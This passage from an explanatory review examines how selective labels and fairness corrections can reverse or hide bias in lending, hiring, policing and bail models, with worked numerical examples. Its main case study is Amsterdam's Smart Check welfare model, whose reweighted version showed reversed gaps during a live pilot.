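Selective labels are outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 review of prediction in public institutions, describes this problem in bail decisions. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so a test of a risk score on past cases measures its errors only for defendants whom judges released.

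Some fairness checks become meaningless on such records. In the first bank example, the true positive rates were 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The only repayers in the bank's records are those it approved, so both rates appear to be 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that equal opportunity always seems to hold when an analyst looks only at accepted people. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it depends on decisions, not outcomes.

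### How a model can favour the group a manager rejected

Suppose all of a firm's applicants have identical CVs, but the manager learns more about them from interviews. A third of them have a 90% chance of succeeding in the job, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 30% chance. The proportions are the same in groups A and B, so both groups average 60%. The manager is prejudiced against group A and hires its members only if their chance is at least 80%, while members of group B need only 50%.

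The firm then trains a model on the people it hired. In group B these are the top two-thirds, who succeed 75% of the time. In group A they are the top third, who succeed 90% of the time. Since the CVs are identical and nobody recorded the interviews, the model can learn only these two success rates. It overrates both groups, but group A by more, and would rank all of group A's applicants above group B's.

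Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this pattern bias reversal. It requires three things: selective labels, a decision-maker who sets a different bar for one group out of prejudice, and information that influenced the decisions but is missing from the data. In the hiring version of their model, the manager hires an applicant if

m + u ≥ c + τ

Here m is the average chance of success for people in the applicant's group with the same recorded characteristics, and u is the amount the manager's unrecorded information adds to or subtracts from m. The ordinary bar is c, and τ (tau) is the manager's taste for discrimination, which raises the bar for the disadvantaged group and is zero for the other group. In the example, m is 0.6, u is +0.3, 0 or −0.3, c is 0.5, and τ is 0.3 for group A.

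In the proof, the manager hires only people for whom u is at least c + τ − m, and a model trained on those people predicts m plus their average u. More prejudice means a higher τ, which raises the cut-off for u. The average of the numbers above a cut-off cannot fall when the cut-off rises, so more prejudice leads to an equal or higher prediction for the disadvantaged group. The prediction for the other group does not change.

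Rambachan and Roth state their Theorem 1 for police searches, where prejudiced officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. Those searches find contraband less often, so a model trained on them predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians. The result also holds if officers misjudge people at random, provided the errors meet a technical condition.

### A fairness drive that lowers a group's score

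Now suppose the firm launches a fairness drive and the manager hires everyone in group A. The retrained model learns group A's true average, 0.6. The manager still rejects the bottom third of group B, so the model still learns 0.75 for that group, and group A falls from first place to last.

If the firm hires applicants who score at least 0.7, the first model accepts everyone with this CV, while the retrained model accepts everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Even the prejudiced manager hired a third of group A. Keeping the old records makes group A's score fall less, but it still ends up below 0.7. With 300 applicants from group A before the drive and 300 during it, the firm has 100 hires who average 90% and 300 who average 60%, so the model learns a score of 0.675.

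If the manager had instead applied the 50% bar to both groups, the model would have learned a success rate of 0.75 for each. That would have ended group A's advantage in the model without putting either group at a disadvantage. The harm came from retraining the model as if the two groups' success rates were comparable, even though the groups had passed different bars.

### How the label changes the direction

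The same hiring records can produce the opposite ranking if the developer chooses a different label. Some hiring models predict whether a manager would have hired the applicant. Other models, including some in medicine, count every unobserved outcome as zero, which here would mean counting every rejected applicant as a failure. The table gives the score each kind of model would learn in the example.

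| What the model predicts | Group B | Group A, prejudiced manager | Group A, after the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Being hired, among all applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Success, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern holds generally. A model that predicts outcomes among selected people reverses the bias, while a model that uses either of the other two labels inherits it, so more prejudice leads to worse scores for the disadvantaged group. The fairness drive also has opposite effects, putting group A last under the first label and first under the other two.

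A firm whose past hiring was highly prejudiced may earn more from a model that repeats the prejudice than from one that reverses it. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares a model that predicts success among people hired, which reverses the bias, with one that predicts the hiring decision, which repeats it. Under Jin's assumptions, the two are equally profitable at a single level of past prejudice. Below that level the firm earns more from the first model, and above it from the second. An extremely prejudiced manager hires only a few outstanding members of the disadvantaged group, so a model that learns from them can badly overrate the rest of the group.

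All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If ratings at work are biased, even a model that predicts success among hired people can inherit the bias. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training. That group's true positive rate fell in every dataset tested, while the other group's stayed stable in several. Even with weak label noise, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data was better than including its mislabelled records.

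Bias reversal can also fail if the model cannot use group membership. Suppose a policing model's only input is the location of a stop, and nearly all white pedestrians are in the north of a city and nearly all Black pedestrians in the south. If prejudiced officers carry out many fruitless searches of the few Black pedestrians in the north, the predicted risk there falls, which mostly benefits white pedestrians. If other inputs reveal race perfectly, leaving race out changes nothing, so bias reversal still holds.

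### Two kinds of evidence from New York

Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and sometimes searched people in the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and used half of those searches to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. They based the estimate on the person's characteristics, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop.

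In the other half, they set a different risk cut-off for each race and treated searches below it as if they had never happened. By moving the cut-offs, they simulated police forces with different levels of prejudice. Each force searched half of the people, but the Black share of those searched ranged from 80% to 95%. The researchers then trained new models without the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for unrecorded information.

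As the simulated prejudice increased, a model that predicted contraband among the people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted who would be searched, or that counted unsearched people as carrying no contraband, placed more Black people there. The simulation confirms that the effect can appear with real characteristics and a limited number of cases. It does not show how New York's officers behaved, because the researchers set the cut-offs themselves.

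A model may also treat the disadvantaged group worse overall despite bias reversal. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied an algorithm for bail decisions. It recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or commit another offence. Prejudiced release decisions may have shifted the algorithm's scores in Black defendants' favour, but if so, other influences outweighed this effect. Criminal records may be one of them, since biased policing can give a Black defendant more prior convictions than a white defendant who poses the same risk.

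### When a correction relies on selected records

Correcting a model with records that earlier decisions selected can introduce the unfairness that the correction was meant to remove. Suppose a bank's credit score works equally well for groups A and B, and each group has 300 applicants who would repay. The bank used to lend to all 300 in group B but was stricter with group A.

| Credit score | Would repay, in each group | Of these, in group B's loan records | Of these, in group A's loan records |
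|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Low | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The bank now plans to approve everyone with a high or medium score. That rule would approve 200 of the 300 reliable applicants in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But when the bank tests it on its old loans, the rule appears to favour group A, with a true positive rate of 100% in group A (150 of 150) and 67% in group B (200 of 300).

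To close this apparent gap, the bank requires a high score from group A. Group A's rate in the records falls to 100 of 150, or 67%, which matches group B's. But among all reliable applicants, the bank now approves 67% of group B and only 33% of group A. Because of the correction, it refuses loans to 100 reliable people in group A, which it had already treated more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. They trace the problem to a "disparate benefit of the doubt". The old lender lent to people with mediocre scores in one group but not in the other, so its records make it look as if nearly all reliable people in the second group have high scores. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the researchers equalised true positive rates on past loans. Whenever they set the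 common rate between 58% and 95%, the rule disadvantaged the group that had started with less access to credit.

Kallus and Zhou also used the New York stop-and-frisk records to train a model that chooses whom to search for weapons. After a correction for equal opportunity, the model targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then estimated the rates for the city's whole population.

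| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted |
|---|---|
| White | 11% |
| Black | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% |
| Other | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 20% |

A stricter correction that also equalised the rate of missed weapons reduced the differences, but the rates still ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people. For these estimates, Kallus and Zhou adjusted for race and police precinct, but otherwise assumed that the people officers stopped resembled their neighbours, including in behaviour that looked suspicious. Officers often stop people because of such behaviour, so the exact figures are doubtful.

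These findings are compatible with bias reversal. Rambachan and Roth study past decisions that depended on unrecorded information, and this dependence distorts the scores themselves. In their main interpretation, Kallus and Zhou assume that past decisions depended only on recorded information, so the scores are right for everyone and the error arises when the developer measures fairness. A bank whose loan officers used both recorded and unrecorded information could have both problems.

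### Recovering the missing outcomes

If the bank has kept its rejected applications, it can give more weight to loans that resemble them. In the example, half of group A's reliable applicants with medium scores are in the records, so each should count twice. But reweighting cannot make up for the missing applicants with low scores, because none of them got a loan. It also assumes that past decisions did not depend on unrecorded information, and that applicants who withdrew, perhaps for a better offer, were as reliable as similar people who stayed.

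An organisation can avoid these assumptions by sometimes selecting people at random. Suppose the prejudiced manager sees 300 applicants from group A and hires the top 100, plus a random tenth of the other 200. The random hires are ten people with a 60% chance of success and ten with a 30% chance. If the firm counts each random hire ten times, it expects 90 successes from the top 100 and 90 from the random hires. That makes 180 out of 300, which matches the true average of 60%.

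The disadvantage is that a few lucky hires can change the result, because each random hire stands for ten people. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, reduce this problem by also learning from the characteristics of rejected applicants, whose outcomes remain unknown. In their tests, this gave fairer and more stable decisions than an earlier method that ignored rejected applicants. Another disadvantage of random selection is that some of the people it selects will fail or default.

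Courts sometimes produce similar evidence without a deliberate experiment. New York City assigns defendants to bail judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use misconduct rates among defendants released by judges with high release rates to estimate what the rate would be if a judge released everyone.

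A conventional model, trained only on released defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, a difference of 8%. The researchers adjusted the inputs to remove racial differences among defendants with the same potential, and corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. The gap disappeared, and the model's mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, fell by 12.1%. Fairness and accuracy improved together in this case because the conventional model had learned from an unrepresentative sample. But the method uses each defendant's race, which may conflict with US anti-discrimination law.

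It is cheaper to fill in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions, but this can hide a gap. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when an analyst compares the share of each group that would repay, the error in the estimated gap is

(rejection rate × average prediction error) in one group − (rejection rate × average prediction error) in the other

The prediction error is the average error for rejected people. Suppose the bank rejects 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and its predictions overestimate the repayment rate of rejected people by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated share of the whole group that would repay is 8 points too high for group A and 4 points too high for group B. The comparison therefore favors group A by 4 points, even though the prediction error is the same for both groups.

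### When a fairness constraint repairs biased data

Sometimes a fairness constraint corrects for flawed records without anyone recovering the missing outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study training data in which some of the disadvantaged group's successes are missing or wrongly recorded as failures. They ask when a constraint makes training produce the best rule, the one a developer would have found with correct data.

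Suppose the best rule would accept 90 people in the disadvantaged group, of whom 60 would succeed and 30 would fail. If two-thirds of the successes are missing from the records, 20 successes and 30 failures remain. Rejecting all 90 people then appears more accurate than accepting them, so ordinary training produces a rule that rejects them.

Equal opportunity prevents this. If the model rejects every successful person in the disadvantaged group, it must also reject every successful person in the other group, whose records are intact. That adds so many errors that the best rule usually wins. When the only flaw is missing successes, the condition is

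(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η (eta) is the best rule's error rate and β (beta) is the share of the group's successes that remain in the data. In the example, η and β are both one-third, and the condition holds as long as the disadvantaged group makes up less than three-quarters of the population. If its share is larger, the most accurate-looking rule that satisfies equal opportunity rejects everyone in both groups.

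The table compares three corrections. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Reweighting here means giving the disadvantaged group's successes more weight until they are as common as the other group's.

| Correction | Successes missing | Successes recorded as failures | Both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Can recover the best rule | Can recover the best rule | Can recover the best rule |
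| Equalised odds | Can recover the best rule | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Can fail |

Demographic parity can fail even when the best rule makes no mistakes. Suppose half of each group would succeed, but half of the disadvantaged group's successes are missing from the data. The best rule then selects half of the other group's records but a third of the disadvantaged group's. To equalise the rates on these records, the model would have to select people who would fail.

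Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, a separate rule for each group, the same true success rate in both groups, and a best rule that is equally accurate for both. Under these assumptions, equal opportunity is guaranteed to work on data with both flaws, however severe, if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best rule errs less than 25% of the time.

The most important assumption for lending is that successes are missing at random, regardless of a person's other characteristics. If half of group A's reliable applicants had been missing from every row of the credit-score table, the true positive rate in the records would have been correct and the bank would have had no reason to raise the cut-off. In practice, loan officers choose people with high scores, so the missing successes are mostly among people with low scores. Lending records are therefore closer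 to Kallus and Zhou's case, in which equal opportunity can perpetuate the harm.

### Runaway loops in predictive policing

When an organisation keeps retraining a model on the results of the model's own decisions, a small initial error can grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with an urn of coloured balls. The urn represents the crime records, and each of two areas has its own colour. Each day a police officer draws a ball to decide which area to patrol, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds a ball of that area's colour, which makes future patrols there more likely.

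If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, so the department never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the department eventually sends every patrol to area B, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52% there.

The reason is that the records count patrols as well as crime. Suppose area B already gets 60% of patrols. Its share of newly discovered crimes will be

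(0.6 × 11%) ÷ (0.6 × 11% + 0.4 × 10%) = 62%

The new records raise area B's share of the urn above 60%, which brings it more patrols and an even larger share of the next records. The process repeatedly counts unobserved outcomes as zero, so an area without patrols appears to have no crime.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report crime accurately, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B about 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, area B would get 82% instead of the correct 75%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

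Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the department ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover in area A and 10% of those in area B. With equal crime rates, officers discover nine times as many crimes in area A, but the department keeps 10% of them, compared with 90% in area B, so both areas add the same number of records. Reported crimes need a separate adjustment because they do not depend on patrols in the same way.

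The researchers tested the method on two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past drug incidents. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. Using only discovered crimes, the urn model eventually sent all patrols there, while the corrected version settled near the right share. The researchers also applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime much as seismologists forecast aftershocks. Its forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. The method needs no access to the program's internal workings. However, it assumes that reports and discoveries reflect true crime rates, and people in some areas report fewer of the crimes they experience.

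### Comparing policing algorithms in Baltimore

A city that abandons predictive software still needs some way to allocate patrols, and the alternative may also have a feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. They tested one hot-spot model that used the past month's records and another that used a longer history, starting with a year.

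The researchers simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using the city's real crime records. Each day, the simulated officers detected some crimes, which influenced the next day's patrols. The eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents reported crimes, and whether the simulation included all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six settings, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. The hot-spot model with the longer history had the largest gap in seven. Over this period, a city that replaced PredPol with hot-spot policing to be fairer could have widened the racial gap.

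PredPol's advantage might not last. Under PredPol, patrols became more unequal across individual neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month hot-spot model and three for the longer one. PredPol had led more often on the first day, but on the final day the longer hot-spot model detected the largest share of crimes in six settings.

The direction of the racial gap depended on the crimes in the data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Residents may experience more patrols as protection or as harassment.

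The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete account of crime, although earlier policing influenced those records. It also assumes that residents of every neighbourhood are equally likely to report a crime and that patrols do not deter crime. Its results are better evidence of how the algorithms behave than of what would happen in the city.

In some settings the racial gap narrowed during the simulation, but only when patrols had initially favoured one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap could shrink to zero and then grow in the opposite direction, so a city that checked it only while it was shrinking might mistake the start of a direction flip for progress.

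## Amsterdam's welfare model: a correction that flipped in use

The third premise behind fairness corrections is that the people in the data used to measure a gap resemble the people the model will be used on. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, was a public test of this premise. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migration background. The city corrected the model, and in further tests that gap almost disappeared. When the city then used the model on new applicants, a gap appeared in the opposite direction.

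### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports figures from a city official showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

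In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model turned the inputs into a risk score between 0 and 1 and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

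The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model therefore learned mostly from people who had already aroused suspicion, a form of the selective labels problem. The city also admitted that its labels left room for subjective judgement.

An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council still called for the experiment to end. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

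### The first model's gaps

The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for both measures and two others.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
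|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. If the city had counted only people whose applications did not warrant investigation, the difference would have been 70%. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, was higher for Dutch applicants. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

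These percentages are consistent with 120 of 876 Dutch applicants and 61 of 345 non-Dutch applicants being wrongly flagged. These reconstructed counts can be used to estimate the role of chance with a 95% confidence interval, a range of true values compatible with the data. For the false positive share, the ratio between the groups is 1.29, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.71. That interval includes 1, which would mean no gap, so chance alone could explain the difference. For the false positive rate, the ratio is 1.70, with an interval from 1.33 to 2.16, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

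The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

### How the reweighting worked

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. It did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

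The reconstructed counts give a rough idea of how large such weights can be, although they compare Dutch with non-Dutch applicants instead of Western with non-Western ones. They imply that 206 of the 345 non-Dutch applicants (60%) were worth investigating, compared with 412 of the 876 Dutch applicants (47%). Under the standard formula described earlier, a non-Dutch case worth investigating would get a weight of 0.85, and any other non-Dutch case would get 1.23. The weights for Dutch applicants would be 1.08 and 0.93.

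Ionescu and colleagues explain what these weights do in logistic regression, a standard statistical model, when group membership is an input. The weights move every score in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a chance p:

shift = log-odds for everyone − log-odds for the group

For non-Dutch applicants, the reconstructed counts give a shift of −0.37, which is equivalent to raising their threshold from 0.56 to about 0.65. For Dutch applicants the shift is +0.14, equivalent to lowering the threshold to about 0.52. The shifts depend only on the training data, so they stay the same even if the difference between the groups is smaller or larger among later applicants.

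Amsterdam's model did not use nationality as an input, so reweighting could work only by changing how the 15 inputs affected the score. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects are harder to predict in this situation. In testing, the correction still made the false positive share almost the same for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected when the groups' base rates differ. In the city's tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

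### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

| Who made the selection | Sex more often wrongly flagged | Nationality more often wrongly flagged |
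|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model, in tests | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men | Little difference |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

Both gaps ran in the opposite direction from the first model's but in the same direction as the caseworkers'. Whether the model treated women worse than the caseworkers had therefore depends on whether its gap was larger than theirs, and the pilot could not settle this. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city had no human decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person also reviewed each application, but this may refer to the employee who checked applications after the model had labelled them.

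The accounts also disagree about whether the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. If so, the city wrongly investigated more people than before. But openresearch.amsterdam, a site that publishes the city's research, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse's version is better supported because it draws on detailed totals from the city, while the city's summary gives no figures.

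The city called its own analysis of bias in the pilot inconclusive. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final decision to autumn 2024. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

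The bias remained after the pilot ended because the city returned to the caseworkers' method, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to that method was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

### Why the gaps may have flipped

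No published account establishes why the gaps changed direction. One possible cause is that the new applicants differed from the people in the test data. In the reconstructed counts, 51% of cases were worth investigating, about the same share as in the training data. A test on such cases is weak evidence about ordinary applications, because most of those probably contain no serious error.

However, a drop in the share of applicants worth investigating could not easily have caused the flip by itself. Suppose that in testing, the corrected model wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group, and that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants are worth investigating. The model then flags 28% of blameless Dutch applicants (15/53) and 38% of blameless non-Dutch applicants (15/40). If only 10% of new applicants in each group are worth investigating, and the model flags blameless applicants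 at the same rates, it will wrongly flag about 25% of all Dutch applicants and 34% of all non-Dutch applicants.

This would restore the original gap instead of reversing it. The gap would reverse only if errors remained much more common among non-Dutch applicants, or if the blameless applicants were different. For example, more of the blameless Dutch applicants in the pilot might have had the kind of housing history that the model associated with risk.

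The threshold was probably too low for the new applicants. Because half of the training cases were worth investigating, the model's scores were too high for a population in which few are. If the true share was 7%, and applicants with and without errors otherwise looked the same as in training, the scores can be corrected with this formula:

true odds = odds implied by the score × odds in the new population ÷ odds in the training data

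A score of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27. The base odds are about 0.075 in the new population and 1 in the training data, so a person with this score has true odds of about 0.096, or a 9% chance. To flag only people with a true chance above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

Lighthouse Reports thinks a low threshold explains the excess flags but finds the change in bias harder to explain. A low threshold increases wrongful flags in every group, and it can reverse a gap between groups only if their scores are distributed differently. This could happen if, for instance, more blameless men have very high scores but more blameless women have scores just above 0.56.

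Subjective labels could also have reversed the measured gaps without any change in the model's behaviour. The city counts a flag as wrong only if an investigator clears the applicant. Suppose the model flags 20 blameless people in each nationality group, and investigators clear all 20 Dutch applicants but only 14 of the others. The city would then record more wrongful flags for Dutch applicants, although investigators treated the non-Dutch applicants worse. The same problem affects the comparison with caseworkers. Investigators may also have judged cases differently in the pilot than in the earlier tests, since only their findings in the pilot had consequences for applicants.

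Another possibility is that the reweighting overcorrected. The nationality gap had almost closed on the test data, but the corrected model may have attached more risk to characteristics common among Western applicants, and these could have been more common in the pilot. This explanation fits the nationality gap better than the gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct. It could explain both only if the same characteristics were also common among women.

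Chance is difficult to rule out in a pilot of this size. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.92 to 1.61, so the 22% difference could be due to chance. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47, which would just exclude a ratio of 1. The city's verdict of "inconclusive" is therefore compatible with the gaps Lighthouse found.

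More detailed records might distinguish between these explanations, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing them. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but it had to trust the city on this. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differ from those in the city's own bias report. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show whether the pilot's applicants had different combinations of inputs.

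### Corrections that fail on a new population

Other research supports the concern that a correction may fail when the population changes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models that diagnose disease from medical images. Corrections narrowed gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographic groups tended to be fairer in the new settings.

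Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show why a population's make-up matters. Reweighting moves each group's scores towards the overall average, which is closer to the larger group's average, so the smaller group's scores move further. When the group with more illness made up 20% of patients, as in the set-up described earlier, its log-odds shifted by −0.26 and missed cases rose by 6 percentage points. When that group was the majority, the shift was −0.07 and the rise was 2 percentage points. A hospital that adopted a model reweighted elsewhere would also adopt a shift suited to the other hospital's patients.

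Reweighting can also overshoot and create a gap even when the population has not changed. Ionescu and colleagues tested six types of model, including a decision tree. When the smaller group had more illness, the tree's rates of missed cases initially differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the groups. After reweighting, they differed by 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The models used group membership as an input, so this result does not show that the same thing happened in Amsterdam.

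Using a model can even change the population it is applied to. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) analyse this problem in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*. For example, a hospital model might flag 100 patients in each of two groups for extra care, where 60 in each group would return to hospital without it. If the care prevents 30 returns in the first group but only 10 in the second, an auditor who looks only at what happened will count 70 false positives in the first group and 50 in the second, although the model was equally accurate for both. If the hospital then corrects this apparent gap by flagging fewer patients in the first group, it will take care away from the group that benefits more from it.

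It is unclear how often corrected models fail in public services. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system using five years of decisions, notes that few independent researchers have evaluated systems in use. Amsterdam's experience may be common, or the city may have checked more carefully than most.

### Errors that move to other groups

Among blameless applicants, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged before the correction. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting also widened this gap. The city later explained that it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

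This can happen because the model scores people in every group on the same inputs. A hypothetical risk score adds 10 points for several past addresses, which are more common among non-Western applicants, and 5 points for a crowded home, which is more common among parents. Reweighting might reduce the first penalty to 4 points and increase the second to 9. Non-Western applicants would then score lower on average, but a parent in a crowded home who had always lived at one address would score 4 points higher and might cross the threshold. Non-Western parents in crowded homes could lose part of the reduction intended for them.

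Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole, but that the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The invented figures below show how separate checks by sex and nationality could miss this.

| Wrongly flagged per 100 applicants | Western | Non-Western |
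|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 | 10 |
| Women | 10 | 20 |

If the four groups are equally large, the model wrongly flags 15% of men, of women, of Western applicants and of non-Western applicants. Both checks find no gap, yet the model wrongly flags non-Western women twice as often as non-Western men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, they propose training a model against an automated auditor that repeatedly searches for the combination of characteristics with the largest gap, so the developer does not have to name every vulnerable group in advance.

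Such a search needs enough people in each combination. The reconstructed test data contain only 61 wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants. Dividing them equally by sex and parenthood would leave about 15 in each group, so a few decisions by investigators could make a gap appear or disappear.

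## When a favourable decision harms its recipient

The fourth premise behind fairness corrections is that a favourable decision benefits its recipient. This is a safe assumption when a city reduces the number of people it wrongly flags for fraud, because a wrongful investigation is bad for almost anyone. A loan is a less certain benefit, because a borrower who cannot repay it ends up with debts and a worse credit record. Researchers have tested the premise mainly on lending.

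### The one-step model

The earlier credit-score example follows a model by Liu and colleagues. The model starts with a group's score distribution, meaning the share of its members at each credit score. Each score implies a chance of repaying, which is the same in both groups. The bank sets a threshold for each group, and the result of interest is the change in the group's average score:

average change = sum over all scores of (share of the group at that score × chance of getting a loan × expected change for a borrower)

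With the values used earlier, +75 points for repayment and −150 for default, a borrower with a chance p of repaying can expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

As before, this is positive when p is above 2/3. A bank that loses 4 on a default for every 1 it earns on a repaid loan needs p above 4/5 to expect a profit. If it loses 10, it needs p above 10/11, or about 0.91.

In both cases the bank is stricter than the borrowers' interests require. Liu and colleagues consider this normal, because a bank loses the money it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a borrower repays. A bank like this causes no active harm when it maximises profit, since everyone it approves gains points on average. The assumption would fail if a lender charged so much interest that one repaid loan made up for one default. It would then lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying,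 and borrowers with a chance between 50% and 67% would lose points on average even without a fairness correction.

### The outcome curve

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members, and the bank lends to those with the best scores first.

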